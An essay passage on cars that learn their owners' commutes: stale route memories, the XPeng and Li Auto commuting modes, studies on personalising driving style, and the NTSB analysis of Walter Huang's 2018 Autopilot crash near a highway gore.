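Suppose the commuter passes a builder's skip at the side of the residential street on 15 consecutive weekday mornings before a lorry collects it. Suppose also that the car recalculates MODEST's persistence scores after every trip, and that the skip returns the same number of lidar points each time. If *k* of the *T* stored drives contain the skip, its score is log *k* / log *T*.

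| Mornings with the skip | Score, last 20 drives stored | Score, last 5 drives stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 1 |

With 20 stored drives, the skip crosses the 0.7 threshold on the second Thursday and becomes background. With five, it does so on the first Thursday. Storing fewer drives helps the car adapt faster to real changes, but it also makes the car treat temporary objects as background sooner.

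The lidar still detects a skip that has been classed as background, and a car that avoids every solid object will steer around it. The classification isn't obviously wrong, since the skip is standing still. But if the car uses persistence to decide what belongs to the road, it will treat the skip as part of the layout and may keep swerving around the spot after the lorry has taken the skip away.

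An outdated memory of the route could also cause perception errors. If a pedestrian stands where the skip used to be, Hindsight attaches the skip's numbers to the pedestrian's lidar points. Because it keeps the largest value from any stored drive, one drive with the skip in it may be enough to affect those numbers. With five drives stored, the effect could last all of the following week. Nobody has measured how often this would cause the car to miss a person.

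Cars that always park in the same place raise a similar difficulty. A neighbour's van that stands outside number 12 every morning scores close to 1, so MODEST leaves it out of the first labels. A row of parking bays that is always full would probably score close to 1 too, even if the cars in it are different each day. Self-training recovers many parked cars because they have the same shape as moving ones. It helps less with the skip, because skips are seldom recorded moving.

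### Detecting that a memory is out of date

More recent work addresses this problem. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's logistics company CaiNiao, combines drives by many vehicles into a shared HD map, a survey map of lanes, signs and signals that is accurate to centimetres or decimetres. As a car drives, a neural network compares the map with the camera images to find which mapped elements still match, which are outdated, and which elements on the road are new. The system identifies outdated elements by their confidence scores, which should be much lower. The car then ignores these elements when working out its position, and a central server updates the map.

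A network can also rely too heavily on its map. The network in *NavMapFusion* (2025) draws a detailed map of the road from sensor data and a simpler navigation map, and it sometimes left out parts of the road that the sensors detected but the navigation map lacked. When the researchers deleted more than about 70% of the navigation map's lines, the network did worse than with no map, much like Hindsight with a one-metre position error. Deleting 10% of the lines at random during training made the network more robust and only slightly reduced its accuracy when the map was complete. Like Pomerleau's added shapes, this trains the network on examples where a convenient cue is missing.

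It can be hard even to tell that an object has gone. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), researchers sent Spot, a four-legged robot, back to eight places where it remembered an object. It visited each place six times with the object present and six times after they had removed it. With the objects gone, the robot correctly found none on all 48 visits. But at three of the places, it had also missed a blue chair on all six visits when the chair was there and a person could see it clearly. The robot's records for those places were the same with and without the chair, so no rule based on counting misses could have distinguished a missing chair from a bad detector. The researchers say that stronger sensors could. For our car, a lidar pulse that passed through the skip's old position and hit the wall behind it would show that the skip had gone, unless a parked van blocked the view.

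*SceneEdited* (2025), a collection of outdated city maps paired with fresh sensor data, points out that a system may detect a change without having the precise geometry it needs to correct the map. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still calls the reliable detection of every local change an open problem, and keeping the map current costs money as well. Better test data is arriving. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes 202 hundred-metre squares of central Karlsruhe that its researchers drove in summer 2025 and again the following winter.

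### Seeing the road and reacting to traffic

The Cornell papers scored outlines and boxes on recorded data. No car braked or gave way in response to them, so the papers can't show whether better detection would have led to better decisions. An experiment at Bosch comes closer to separating detection from decisions. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced an end-to-end model's current camera images with stored features from up to ten earlier drives past the same spot. The model still received its own speed, acceleration and instructions such as "turn left", but no information about the current traffic around it.

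With memories but no cameras, the model scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, a widely used test of driving models, compared with 93.7 when it also had cameras and 72.9 when it had neither. It could score this well without cameras because the first version of NAVSIM requires only four seconds of driving, and the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. If the car was already slowing as the clip began, the memory of a pedestrian crossing ahead was often enough for the model to keep braking. The model also drove more cautiously where traffic was usually dense. Removing the cameras hurt performance much more on Bench2Drive and RealEngine, two tests with more demanding scenes in which the model's actions change what happens next.

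A car can do well on a familiar road for some time without reacting to anyone, if nothing unusual happens. A run of smooth trips could therefore mislead a commuter in the same way as the NAVSIM score. Finding out whether the car reacts requires a test in which the child by the primary school does something that no child did on the earlier drives. Hindsight might help the car detect that child sooner, but the decision to brake would depend on a part of the system that the Cornell experiments did not include.

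## Commuting modes and learned driving styles: XPeng and Li Auto

Car companies applied the idea to parking before they applied it to commuting. In *Driving Lessons for Cars* (2017), the German parts supplier Continental announced a function called Trained Parking. The owner switches on a learning mode and drives once from, say, the front door into the garage, while the car records its path and builds a map from its cameras and radars. Next time, the owner stops near the starting point and presses a button. The car finds its position on the map and repeats the manoeuvre. It could store several manoeuvres, each up to several hundred metres long.

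Continental planned a supervised version and an unattended one. In the supervised version, which it expected to reach production in 2020, the car would move only while the owner held down a button on a key or phone. The unattended version would come later and need a second type of sensor, because conditions around the car affect cameras too easily.

Trained Parking resembles the painting robot that inspired redpoint5, except that the car also looks for obstacles. It would drive around a forgotten rubbish bin if it could, and stop for playing children until they moved away. Stopping is nearly always safe in a driveway, but on the four highway miles of our imagined commute, a car that stopped in its lane whenever its software was uncertain could cause a crash.

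XPeng, a Chinese electric-car maker, later offered a similar feature on its P7 saloon. Feng reports in *Tesla rival Xpeng gets self-driving parking assist* that the car could learn a route of up to a kilometre from the entrance of a car park to a particular space. It could memorise 100 spaces, but only one in each car park, and the driver had to stay in the car.

### From the car park to the commute

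By 2023, Chinese carmakers were competing to sell navigation on autopilot (NOA), a Level 2 feature that follows the route in the navigation system, changes lanes and handles junctions. NOA already worked on many highways, but cities were harder, and most systems needed a high-definition (HD) map. According to TMTPost's *Autonomous Driving Technology Finds a New Lane in China* (2023), a map accurate to decimetres cost about 10 yuan per kilometre, while one accurate to centimetres could cost thousands. A survey car mapped only about 100 kilometres a day at centimetre accuracy.

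A commuting mode was a Level 2 feature that owners could use on a route without waiting for a map. It became available after the owner had driven the route manually, in effect surveying the route they cared about most. XPeng proposed the idea in March 2023. In June, the drone maker DJI announced a "memory driving mode" that would run on cheap hardware in a Baojun car.

Li Auto, which makes large family cars, presented its version the same month. Gasgoo's *Li Auto starts media test drive for urban NOA technology* (2023) says that owners would set their commuting route and the car would train on their normal trips. Training would take less than a week for a simple route and two to three weeks for a complex one. The news site CnEVPost reported that Li Auto expected the feature to cover more than 95% of commuting scenarios and to make the car its owner's "exclusive elevator". Unlike an elevator,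 however, a car shares its route with other traffic. Li Auto planned to start with early users in 10 cities in September, reach 100 cities in December, and offer the feature to everyone by the second quarter of 2024.

XPeng's product, AI Valet Driver, followed on 24 October 2023 and needed even less teaching. In its announcement, XPeng (2023) said that one manual drive between any two points in a city would create a memorised route. The driver could activate the feature on later trips for what the company called "advanced assisted driving".

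Some press coverage left out the word "assisted". Credentino wrote in *Chinese brand's new AI Valet learns your commute* that the car could follow a memorised route "without driver assistance" and drive it "on its own" the next time. A reader could reasonably have concluded that this was a Level 4 feature.

Neither company explained why one car needed a single drive and the other up to three weeks. A single drive is more plausible if the car needs only a record of the road, since Hindsight gained very little from earlier drives beyond the second.

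### What the car kept from those drives

In August 2023, a Li Auto product director explained to car owners how the company stored its record of the road in what it called a neural prior network (NPN). According to 42HOW's *Is Human-like Decision Making the Key to NOA in Cities?*, a machine-translated report of the talk, the system extracted features of a junction from several earlier passes and put them in a library. When a car returned to the junction, it combined the stored features with its live view to get a steadier picture of the lanes.

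The director said that Li Auto had developed the algorithm with a Tsinghua University institute and published it that June. The paper is very probably the one by Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Map Prior for Autonomous Driving*, several of whom worked at that institute. Their system divides a city into map tiles, which start out empty, and fills them as cars pass:

1. A neural network turns the images from the car's cameras into a grid of features that represents the road from above. Each cell covers 30 centimetres.
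2. The car fetches the stored features for the same place.
3. The network combines the two grids. It can learn to trust the cameras close to the car, where they see well, and the stored features further away.
4. From the combined grid, it draws the lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road edges.
5. It updates the stored tile for the next car.

The update has to balance two risks. If the tile changes too readily, one car with a poor view can spoil it, but if it changes too slowly, it will describe a road that no longer exists. The network therefore calculates a number *z*, between 0 and 1, for each part of the tile on each pass, and sets

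new memory = (1 − *z*) × old memory + *z* × proposed memory

The proposed memory comes mostly from the new pass but can also draw on the old memory. For simplicity, suppose it contains nothing old and *z* is always 0.2. Ten passes after a junction changes, about 11% of the old memory remains (0.8¹⁰). Those ten passes take less than two and a half hours if a hundred equipped cars use the junction each day, but five working days if our commuter owns the only such car and passes twice a day.

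Xiong and colleagues scored the resulting maps by how much they overlapped with the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. With one of the best camera networks they tried, the stored features raised the score from 43.0 to 48.5. For pedestrian crossings, the hardest to draw, the score rose from 28.9 to 34.1. Not all of the benefit depended on earlier trips. A simplified version of the system gained 3.8 points from earlier trips and 2.3 points just by combining successive moments of the current trip.

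The stored features describe the road, not how anyone drove on it. Li Auto used a separate system to decide how to drive, and trained it to imitate owners in general. Its traffic-light model, for instance, learned from the decisions owners made at lights. The director said that recognising a red or green light is easy but working out which lane it applies to is hard, so the model learned to output the decision directly.

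The weeks of commuting therefore seem very likely to have taught Li Auto's car the route rather than how to drive. The company's plan to let owners share finished routes supports this reading, because a neighbour could use a record of where the lanes run but would have little use for a system that had learned to drive from somebody else's trips. XPeng's case is less clear, because TMTPost reported that the company's feature would also learn the user's driving style, but XPeng's own announcement mentions only the memorised route. One drive might be enough to set a preferred speed or following distance, but it couldn't teach a network to handle city traffic.

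These cars therefore fit the "jumpstart" version of the proposal, and they can't show whether a car could learn to drive from one person.

TMTPost also doubted the quality of the recordings. Owners record their commutes at rush hour, when lorries and queues hide the lane markings, while survey cars often work late at night or early in the morning, when the roads are empty.

No one appears to have published an independent test of how any commuting mode performed. Li Auto invited journalists to try its system in Beijing in June 2023, on a drive through 58 intersections, but they were testing the general city feature. The company also said that its early users had city NOA switched on for more than 90% of their city driving time, which doesn't show how often they had to correct it. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the learning made these cars safer without a test that counts takeovers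 in the same car, on the same route, before and after the learning period.

### Why Li Auto dropped the memory

Li Auto changed its approach three times in just over a year. Lang Xianpeng, the company's vice president for smart driving, gives the reasons in *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*, an interview from the Chinese outlet 36Kr that KrASIA published in translation.

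Li Auto had first planned to use HD maps from the map supplier AutoNavi, which covered about 20 cities. But when its engineers worked in Wangjing, a busy part of Beijing, the roads kept changing. After roadworks, a detour or even a change to a traffic light, they had to wait for AutoNavi to update the map before they could continue. Around June 2023 they switched to the NPN, which needed stored features only at major junctions and roundabouts and relied on Li Auto's own cars to keep those features up to date.

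This created a different problem, because few Li Autos were on the road in smaller cities. Lang asked, "how would updates happen?" The company could have stayed in the big cities, but he thought customers wouldn't accept that. In December 2023, after reaching 100 cities, Li Auto decided to do without stored features as well.

Lang's objection is weaker for a single commute than for a whole country, because the commuter passes every junction on the route twice a day and would refresh the car's memory of it, if slowly, without anyone else's help. The objection still applies on the first morning after a change, when no equipped car has seen the new layout. Sharing routes between owners makes any one driver less likely to be the first to encounter the change, but someone must still drive the new layout before the memory is updated.

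Lang said that removing the map had made perception much harder, and that any flicker in what the car perceived caused trouble for its control software. He did not claim that fresh stored features made the cars drive worse. Li Auto gave up the memory because it wanted to sell the driving feature everywhere, and that reason doesn't apply to a person with one commute.

In July 2024, Li Auto released the new version to all cars with its more expensive AD Max system. CnEVPost reported that this version used no HD maps or other prior information and worked on any road in China that the navigation system covered. Owners no longer had to teach the car a commute, because the feature was available on that route from the first day.

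The driver still had to watch the road. A few weeks after the release was announced, Li Auto's product manager Zhu Houqiang published a letter listing situations in which owners should be ready to take over. Huanqiu's *理想汽车:智能驾驶不够完美,以下情况要及时接管*, a Chinese news report, summarises the letter. Oncoming cars might turn left across the car's path, and cyclists and pedestrians might do something unexpected. During a left turn through oncoming traffic, a lorry could hide a fast car. When the car merged, another might approach quickly from behind. Zhu also mentioned bad weather, broken road surfaces and low obstacles.

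Learning the route would help with very little on that list. TMTPost similarly concluded in 2023 that a commuting mode might not avoid the real difficulties of city driving.

### The systems of 2026

Li Auto soon replaced the version without maps too. It still depended on hand-written rules, and Lang said that changing one rule would often fix one case and break another. The new system used an end-to-end model, with a second, slower network to interpret unusual scenes such as potholes or a freshly paved road. The code shrank from about 2 million lines in the version with maps to 1.2 million without them, and then to 200,000 in the end-to-end system. According to Gasgoo's *Li Auto rolls out OTA 7.0 system update*, owners received the end-to-end system in January 2025. 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* describes a later model, combining vision, language and driving actions, that was due to reach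 them that August.

KrASIA's *Li Auto advances in self-driving tech* reports that people in the industry worried that each generation of technology arrived before companies had fully introduced the last. This rapid pace may help explain the lack of independent tests, since a commuting mode could be obsolete before anyone had tested it properly.

XPeng has moved in the same direction with its current system, VLA 2.0, an end-to-end model that uses neither HD maps nor lidar. The company began delivering it in China in March 2026. XPeng (2026) calls it "Level 2++ autonomous driving", but SAE International's standard has no such level, and the feature is still Level 2. XPeng says that drivers intervened 25.87% less often per 100 kilometres in the first month after the launch. It doesn't give the starting rate, which matters much more than the percentage to someone hoping to sleep on the way to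 work. The figure could describe a drop from four interventions per 100 kilometres to three, or from 0.4 to 0.3.

Maps are still in use. In April 2026, HERE Technologies offered lane-level map data to Chinese carmakers selling similar systems abroad (*HERE introduces AI-powered, live map intelligence for NOA use cases*, 2026).

A car that can drive anywhere may still drive better in some places than in others. Jia Peng, who led Li Auto's technology research, spent a week testing Tesla's Full Self-Driving system on each coast of the United States in 2024. He told 36Kr that it did well in the west but that takeovers became much more common in Boston and New York. These are one competitor's impressions of an old version. Still, a commuter in a city where the system drives poorly would gain little from a good national average, so they would need evidence from their actual route.

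### Teaching the car a style

An owner's trips could also teach a car how the owner likes to drive, but the commuting modes left this mostly unexplored. Two papers from early 2026 tested this idea directly in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

*Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Person2Drive, a dataset unusually close to repeated commuting. Fifty people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive four simulated routes, each about a kilometre long. They drove two of the routes eight times and the other two twice, producing about 1,000 drives and 55 hours of data. The repetition let the researchers separate a person's habits from chance variation in a single trip.

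To measure style, the researchers picked the ten driving measurements on which people differed most, from a list that included acceleration, lane changes per kilometre and time to collision. They then compared the spread of these measurements between two sets of trips and turned the result into a similarity score, where 1 means identical. Trips by the same person scored 0.941 on average and trips by different people scored 0.681, so by this measure, at least, people do have a recognisable style.

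The researchers started with a model that could already drive, rather than training one from scratch on each person. They trained a small second network to estimate the ten style measurements from a path. They then adjusted only the last stage of the driving model, which chooses the path, to bring its estimated style closer to the owner's.

Personalisation raised the average similarity between the car and its owner only slightly, from 0.665 to 0.680. If that score is comparable with the ones for human trips, the personalised car drove about as much like its owner as a random stranger would. The adjustment closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the original model and the consistency of the owner's own driving. The change was still large enough for people to notice. In a study with 50 participants, 76% preferred the personalised version on one route and 72% on the other.

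Personalising the car did not clearly make it less safe. On the Person2Drive routes, the share of successful runs fell from 98.9% to 98.4%, while the driving score, which rewards progress along the route and deducts points for infractions, rose from 58.2 to 70.1. Some of that rise may reflect extra training on similar roads. On Bench2Drive, a much harder set of scenes, the success rate rose from 13.3% to 15.5%. Because the model failed more than five out of six of these scenes both before and after personalisation, it is a poor test of whether personalisation makes a good driver worse.

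### Drive My Way and the cost of an aggressive style

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started with a stronger model and got a clearer result. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving history, then drove 20 scenarios that included overtaking, merging, junctions and pedestrian crossings. One network learned to match each questionnaire with the way that person drove, and it produced a list of numbers representing the driver. The driving model used these numbers to make small corrections to its planned speed and steering. Reinforcement learning rewarded corrections that brought the car's actions closer to the person's.

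The researchers trained the system on 25 of the drivers and held out five, then reported detailed results for two from each group. They grouped all the drivers into clusters with similar habits and checked whether the car's driving fell into the right cluster. It did on 92% of test routes for the two drivers in the training group and 83% for the two held-out drivers, compared with between 25% and 58% for an older method. Matching a driver's cluster is easier than matching that particular driver. Ten human evaluators also compared the car's driving with the owner's, and their average similarity ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10.

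The system could imitate a stranger's general driving style fairly well from only a questionnaire, so weeks of commuting may not be necessary for this part of the proposal either.

Comparing the four drivers shows the downside. The last column gives the results for emergency-braking scenarios in which the researchers also told the car to drive aggressively.

| Driver | Car's average speed | Average driving score | Emergency braking: normal → aggressive |
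|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 19 mph | 93.4 | 95.1 → 84.0 |
| D2 | 12 mph | 95.4 | 98.6 → 96.7 |
| D3 | 14 mph | 95.3 | 97.9 → 95.9 |
| D4 | 20 mph | 92.0 | 94.0 → 93.2 |

The cars that imitated the two faster drivers had the lower scores. D4's low average comes almost entirely from overtaking, where the car that imitated D4 scored 80.6 and the other three scored above 97. The pattern is only suggestive, because with four drivers and three test routes per scenario type, one bad run could account for a difference like this.

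The instructions provide somewhat better evidence, because Wang and colleagues tested them across the whole of Bench2Drive, ending each run at the first collision. When told to drive conservatively, the car completed 71.6% of the routes and took 47 seconds on average. When told to drive aggressively, it took 27 seconds and its success rate fell to 67.4%. The drop is partly a result of how the car was trained, because an aggressive instruction made the training reward speed more heavily and accept a shorter time to collision. When they kept the balance between safety, speed and comfort fixed, the success rate under aggressive instructions was 71.0%, but the car's style also changed much less.

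Neither system has driven a real car with a real owner. Simulation may be enough to show that copying a hurried driver has drawbacks, but not how serious they would be on a real road.

### Driving like the owner or driving well

In the 36Kr interview, Lang said that only 3% of Li Auto's 800,000 owners, or about 24,000 people, drove well enough to supply training data for the end-to-end model. The company rejected even skilled drivers if they often accelerated or braked sharply, swerved suddenly or triggered automatic emergency braking. According to the Chinese car site QCTT, it later kept 5% of the data from 1.16 million users. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 3%, because it is a share of data rather than of drivers.

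The other 97% were not necessarily dangerous, because Li Auto based its standard on its staff's subjective assessments and seems to have cared about a smooth ride as well as a safe one. But the 3% figure is awkward for the commuting proposal, in which the car learns from one driver and cannot choose a better one. A randomly chosen owner would have a 97% chance of being unsuitable to learn from by Li Auto's standard.

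Suppose our commuter brakes late outside the primary school and follows too closely on the highway. A car that copies the commuter will repeat these bad habits every working day. If it instead drives like the best drivers among Li Auto's owners, it may feel slow and unfamiliar, and the commuter may keep pressing the accelerator. The commuter might prefer the car that copies them, but much of the risk falls on the children outside the school, who have had no say in it.

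The obvious compromise is to personalise only among safe choices. The car could learn that its owner likes a three-second gap instead of two and a half, or prefers to join the exit lane early, but it would ignore a preference for a half-second gap. Both simulator studies did something like this by leaving most of the original model unchanged. The aggressive runs in *Drive My Way* show that this is not enough by itself, since a small correction to speed can still be wrong when the car ahead brakes hard, so the limits have to come from a source other than the owner's trips.

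Choosing only smooth drivers also brings back Pomerleau's problem that people who drive too well give the car too few examples of how to recover. Some drivers trigger emergency braking because they drive badly, but others do so because they met something unexpected. A company that removes both groups loses examples of recoveries as well as mistakes.

Li Auto responded by also learning from takeovers. When a driver corrects the car, the recording goes back to the company, which uses a generative model to simulate similar situations. The next version has to handle the original mistake and then pass a wider set of tests before release. As with DAgger, the useful examples come from situations the car's own driving created. An owner well outside the best 3% can still supply them, because even a clumsy takeover can show where the car went wrong.

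## The fatal crash on a familiar commute: Mountain View, 2018

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, commuted from Foster City, California, to Sunnyvale in a Tesla Model X and drove this road several times a week. In the month before he died, he took over from the car at least twice, probably at the same point on his drive to work. On Friday, 23 March 2018, Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, steered the car out of its lane. Huang did not correct it, and the car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph.

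Like the proposal, Huang's case involved a familiar route, many uneventful trips, and a driver who had corrected the car's mistakes. But unlike the later Chinese commuting modes, Autopilot did not learn its owner's commute.

### The last six seconds

Huang left his son's preschool at 8:59 a.m. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), he drove for 28 minutes and 33 seconds. Autopilot was active for more than three quarters of that time, including the last 19 minutes. He had set it to cruise at 75 mph, 10 mph over the limit, and to follow the car ahead as closely as the system allowed.

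In Mountain View, a left-hand exit lane splits away from US Highway 101. Huang was in the next lane, which continues along the highway. A paved triangle called a gore separates the two lanes, widening to 17.5 feet over 630 feet. The concrete barrier stands at the wide end, behind a crash attenuator, a cushion that collapses to slow a car gradually. The gore has a white line down each side, as a lane does, and at the time it had no stripes across the middle.

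| Time before impact | Distance from attenuator | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 s | 560 ft | 64 mph | Autopilot steers left towards the gore and detects no hands on the wheel |
| 3.9 s | 375 ft | 62 mph | The car is fully inside the gore, no longer detects a car ahead and starts to accelerate |
| 1.9 s | 190 ft | 65 mph | The car is still accelerating and has given no warning |
| 0 s | 0 ft | 71 mph | The car hits the attenuator; Huang has neither braked nor steered |

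The impact tore off the front of the Tesla, and two other cars then collided with it. One of their drivers had minor injuries. Bystanders pulled Huang out before fire engulfed the car, but he died in hospital that afternoon.

### Why nothing stopped the car

Investigators never established exactly why Autopilot steered left. The line between Huang's lane and the gore had faded along the first half of the gore, while the line on the far side was easier to see. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost track of the lane, had picked up the stronger line on the left, or both. Bright sun was also shining towards the camera, but investigators could see the lines when they drove through at about the same time of day four days later. The NTSB therefore attributed the error to the limits of Tesla's vision software.

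On 14 March, Tesla released a software update meant to recognise faded lane markings better. It tried 13 times to send the update to Huang's car before the crash, but every attempt failed because of a poor connection. Nobody knows whether the update would have kept the car in its lane.

Once the car was in the gore, the car Huang had been following was no longer in front of it, having stayed in the correct lane. The cruise control detected nothing ahead and accelerated towards 75 mph, which increased the energy of the impact by about 31%. Two months earlier, in Culver City, California, another Tesla on Autopilot had been following a car that changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine. The Tesla accelerated and hit the fire engine at 31 mph.

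Neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated. Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles, not crash attenuators. The US government's tests of such systems also used only vehicle-shaped targets, at speeds of up to 45 mph.

Autopilot's alerts were far too slow for an error like this. The system gauged a driver's attention by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel, though even a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where a driver is looking. On this kind of road, it allowed three minutes without any such force before showing a visual alert, but the car took less than six seconds to go from the first wrong steering movement to the barrier. Huang had received two visual alerts and one audible warning earlier in the trip, but none in the last 15 minutes. European rules required a visual alert after 15 seconds at most. That would still have been too late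 once the car had swerved, but earlier alerts might have regained his attention before then.

Huang was probably looking at his phone. According to its logs, a strategy game was active during his commute on all five mornings that week. In the 11.5 minutes before the crash, the phone transferred an average of 204 kilobytes a minute, consistent with online play. The data can't show whether he was holding the phone, and his wife told investigators that he never played while driving. He travelled more than 500 feet towards a visible barrier without reacting, and the NTSB concluded from this that the game had most likely distracted him. It also cited a study of more than 3,000 people in everyday driving, which found that using a handheld phone made a crash 3.6 times as likely.

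The NTSB concluded that Huang would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working, but a Toyota Prius had crushed it 11 days before his crash. The Prius hit it at more than 75 mph, and its driver survived. The California Highway Patrol did not report the damage to the state's transport department, whose workers discovered it on 20 March but did not replace the attenuator until 26 March.

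In its statement of probable cause, the Board found that Autopilot steered into the gore because of its limitations, and that Huang did not respond because he was distracted, likely by the game, and relied too heavily on Autopilot. It also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash, and that the broken attenuator contributed to the severity of his injuries.

Smith (2018), in *Tesla's Fatal Crash*, criticised Tesla for blaming Huang and the damaged attenuator while praising Autopilot's performance. The NTSB agreed that both had played a part, but it did not treat Huang's inattention as the whole explanation. A system that needs an attentive driver has to account for lapses in attention.

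### What the safe trips concealed

The NTSB found two earlier incidents in a month of data from the car. On 27 February and 19 March, Autopilot steered left, apparently near the same gore, and Huang, whose hands were on the wheel both times, steered back to the right within two seconds. GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* reports that on 27 February Autopilot turned the steering wheel about 6 degrees towards the gore, and Huang then turned it 1.3 degrees the other way. On the day of the crash, Autopilot turned the wheel 5.6 degrees.

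The logs contained no GPS positions, so investigators inferred where these incidents had probably happened from the time of day and Huang's usual route. Electronic Design, covering another NTSB investigation, also describes Tesla's on-board data as "non-geo-located". The investigators examined only 15 days of data, between 9 and 10 a.m., so they may have missed other incidents.

Other evidence makes the inference much stronger. On 19 March, Huang messaged a friend in Chinese that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning" at the Route 85 split. Claims Journal reports that, according to his family, the car had steered towards that spot "many times" and he had told both his wife and his brother about it.

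A count of crashes would have shown none of this. A few days after Huang died, Tesla said its owners had driven that stretch of highway with Autopilot about 85,000 times since 2015 without any accident that it knew of, according to *Tesla defends Autopilot record after feds launch investigation into fatal crash* (2018). Electrek also quotes the company as saying there were "over 200 successful Autopilot trips per day" on that stretch.

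Huang's drives on 27 February and 19 March were presumably among the successful trips, but they succeeded because he grabbed the wheel. If other owners had needed to correct Autopilot there as often as he did, twice in 15 days of data, the 85,000 trips would have included about 11,000 corrections. This is not an estimate of the real number, since many of those owners must have used other lanes or different software. Tesla's figure is compatible with thousands of corrections or almost none, and that difference would matter greatly for a car with nobody watching the road.

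A correction can count as the system working as intended when a person supervises the car, because that person is part of the system, but a correction that the car needed counts as a failure for unattended driving. We can't be certain that either earlier incident would have ended in a crash, because Autopilot might have recovered by itself. On 23 March, it failed to recover in the almost six seconds it had.

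Counting takeovers would be better than counting crashes, but a falling count may mean either that the car has improved or that its driver has stopped watching. Huang did not take over at the gore on 23 March, the day he died, so a tally of takeovers there would make that day look better than 19 March. The drop in interventions that XPeng reported is ambiguous in the same way. To tell the two explanations apart, a company would also need to know where its drivers were looking.

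### Knowing the road and watching it

The NTSB found that Huang was familiar with both the road and the car, and ruled out unfamiliarity with either as a factor in the crash. It described overreliance on Autopilot, but did not try to measure whether knowing the route had made him less attentive.

Research on familiar routes gives some reason to suspect that it could have. *The Real-World Effects of Route Familiarity on Drivers’ Eye Fixations*, a study of drivers at intersections in Changsha, China, reviews earlier findings that people on familiar roads tend to drive faster, follow more closely and become distracted more easily. It cites Intini and colleagues, who found in a large set of accident records that drivers were more prone to accidents on familiar roads. They judged familiarity by how far each driver lived from the crash.

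Distance from home is a crude measure, though, because people do much of their driving near home and could have many crashes there even if each mile were no more dangerous than a mile elsewhere. *Representing Route Familiarity Using the Abstraction Hierarchy Framework* says that researchers define familiarity too broadly, often just by how many times someone has been exposed to a route, and that until recently most studies used simulators. Unfamiliar roads also have risks. *Eye-Tracking Evaluation of Exit Advance Guide Signs in Highway Tunnels* cites an argument that drivers may fail to adapt to the particular dangers of a new place.

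The evidence on supervising automation is more relevant. The NTSB cites research since the 1990s showing that people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention and become complacent when it works reliably for long periods. It also cites a government study in which drivers stayed more attentive when the system prompted them after two seconds of inattention instead of seven.

On a commute, the driver knows the road and the car has handled it many times. Huang also knew where Autopilot was likely to fail, but this apparently did not keep him watching for that place. His phone logs show the game active on his commute on 19 March, the morning he wrote to his friend, and on every commute for the rest of that week.

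As a car learns its owner's commute and makes fewer mistakes, the owner has longer to get used to looking away between them. Suppose the car makes a dangerous mistake every seventh morning at first, but only once in 200 mornings after some training. The owner can then get used to looking away over about 200 uneventful trips. Tesla's support page still says that Autopilot is for use with a "fully attentive driver".

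### Could the car have learned from his corrections?

Nobody can test this now, so any answer is an inference. In principle, Huang's corrections were excellent training data, the kind DAgger collects. The error also seems to have recurred in nearly the same form. A car that had stored "Autopilot steered left here, and the driver steered back" could have stayed in its lane the next time, or asked Huang to drive that stretch himself.

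Tesla had already announced a plan to learn from drivers by location. Fortune (2016) reported that Tesla's cars would gather data on objects such as road signs and bridges and upload it to a central database. ITPro's *How Tesla's Autopilot radar will now learn from human drivers* explains that each car would silently compare when it would have braked with what its driver did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a "geocoded whitelist" so the radar would not cause needless braking there.

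That kind of learning could have led a car to treat the barrier at the gore as harmless, because thousands of cars had driven safely past it in the lane beside it. The barrier was still deadly to a car in the gore. There is no evidence that it was on Tesla's list or that the list affected this crash. But the example shows that a car has to learn which path is safe as well as which objects people usually pass without trouble.

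Learning from the corrections would also have been difficult. If each incident supplied five seconds of useful examples, at ten decisions a second, the two would have produced 100 examples, compared with 270,000 from fifteen half-hour commutes. A network that gave every example equal weight might barely change, the same problem Pomerleau faced with long straight roads. The software would have to give the corrections much more weight.

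The car would also have to work out why the driver made each correction. A driver who steers right may be avoiding a barrier, dodging debris or changing their mind about an exit, and a single correction could mean any of these. A second correction at the same place makes a fault in the car a much more likely explanation, but Huang's second recorded correction came only four days before the crash.

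The fault was also intermittent. Investigators reported no similar incident on 20, 21 or 22 March. If the car had been programmed to treat three mornings without an incident as proof that the problem was gone, it would have allowed automated steering there again by the time of the crash.

Pooling data from many owners would probably have helped. At 200 Autopilot trips a day, Tesla's cars would have made about 4,800 trips along that stretch between 27 February and 22 March. If only 1% of those trips had needed a correction like Huang's, Tesla would have had 48 examples instead of two.

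Even if a car had learned from every correction, those corrections could not have taught it that the attenuator was broken. The damage was new, and it affected what would happen after a mistake rather than how to avoid one. A car that compared the attenuator with its memory of the route might have noticed the changed shape, but it would still have needed to know that a crushed attenuator no longer protects anyone.

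### What to record, and when to refuse the route

Huang's car recorded a good deal about its own movements, but too little to learn from his corrections in this way.

| Information needed | In the 2018 crash data? | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Position, accurate enough to tell one lane from the next | No | Connects corrections made at the same place on different days |
| Steering by the system and by the driver | Yes | Shows what the car did wrong and how the driver corrected it |
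| Camera images and the lane the software detected | Not enough to explain the error | Helps separate a faded line from glare or a driver's change of mind |
| Where the driver was looking | No, only force on the steering wheel | Shows whether a trip without corrections had an attentive supervisor |
| Software version | Yes | Shows whether an update has fixed the fault or merely preceded a few good trips |

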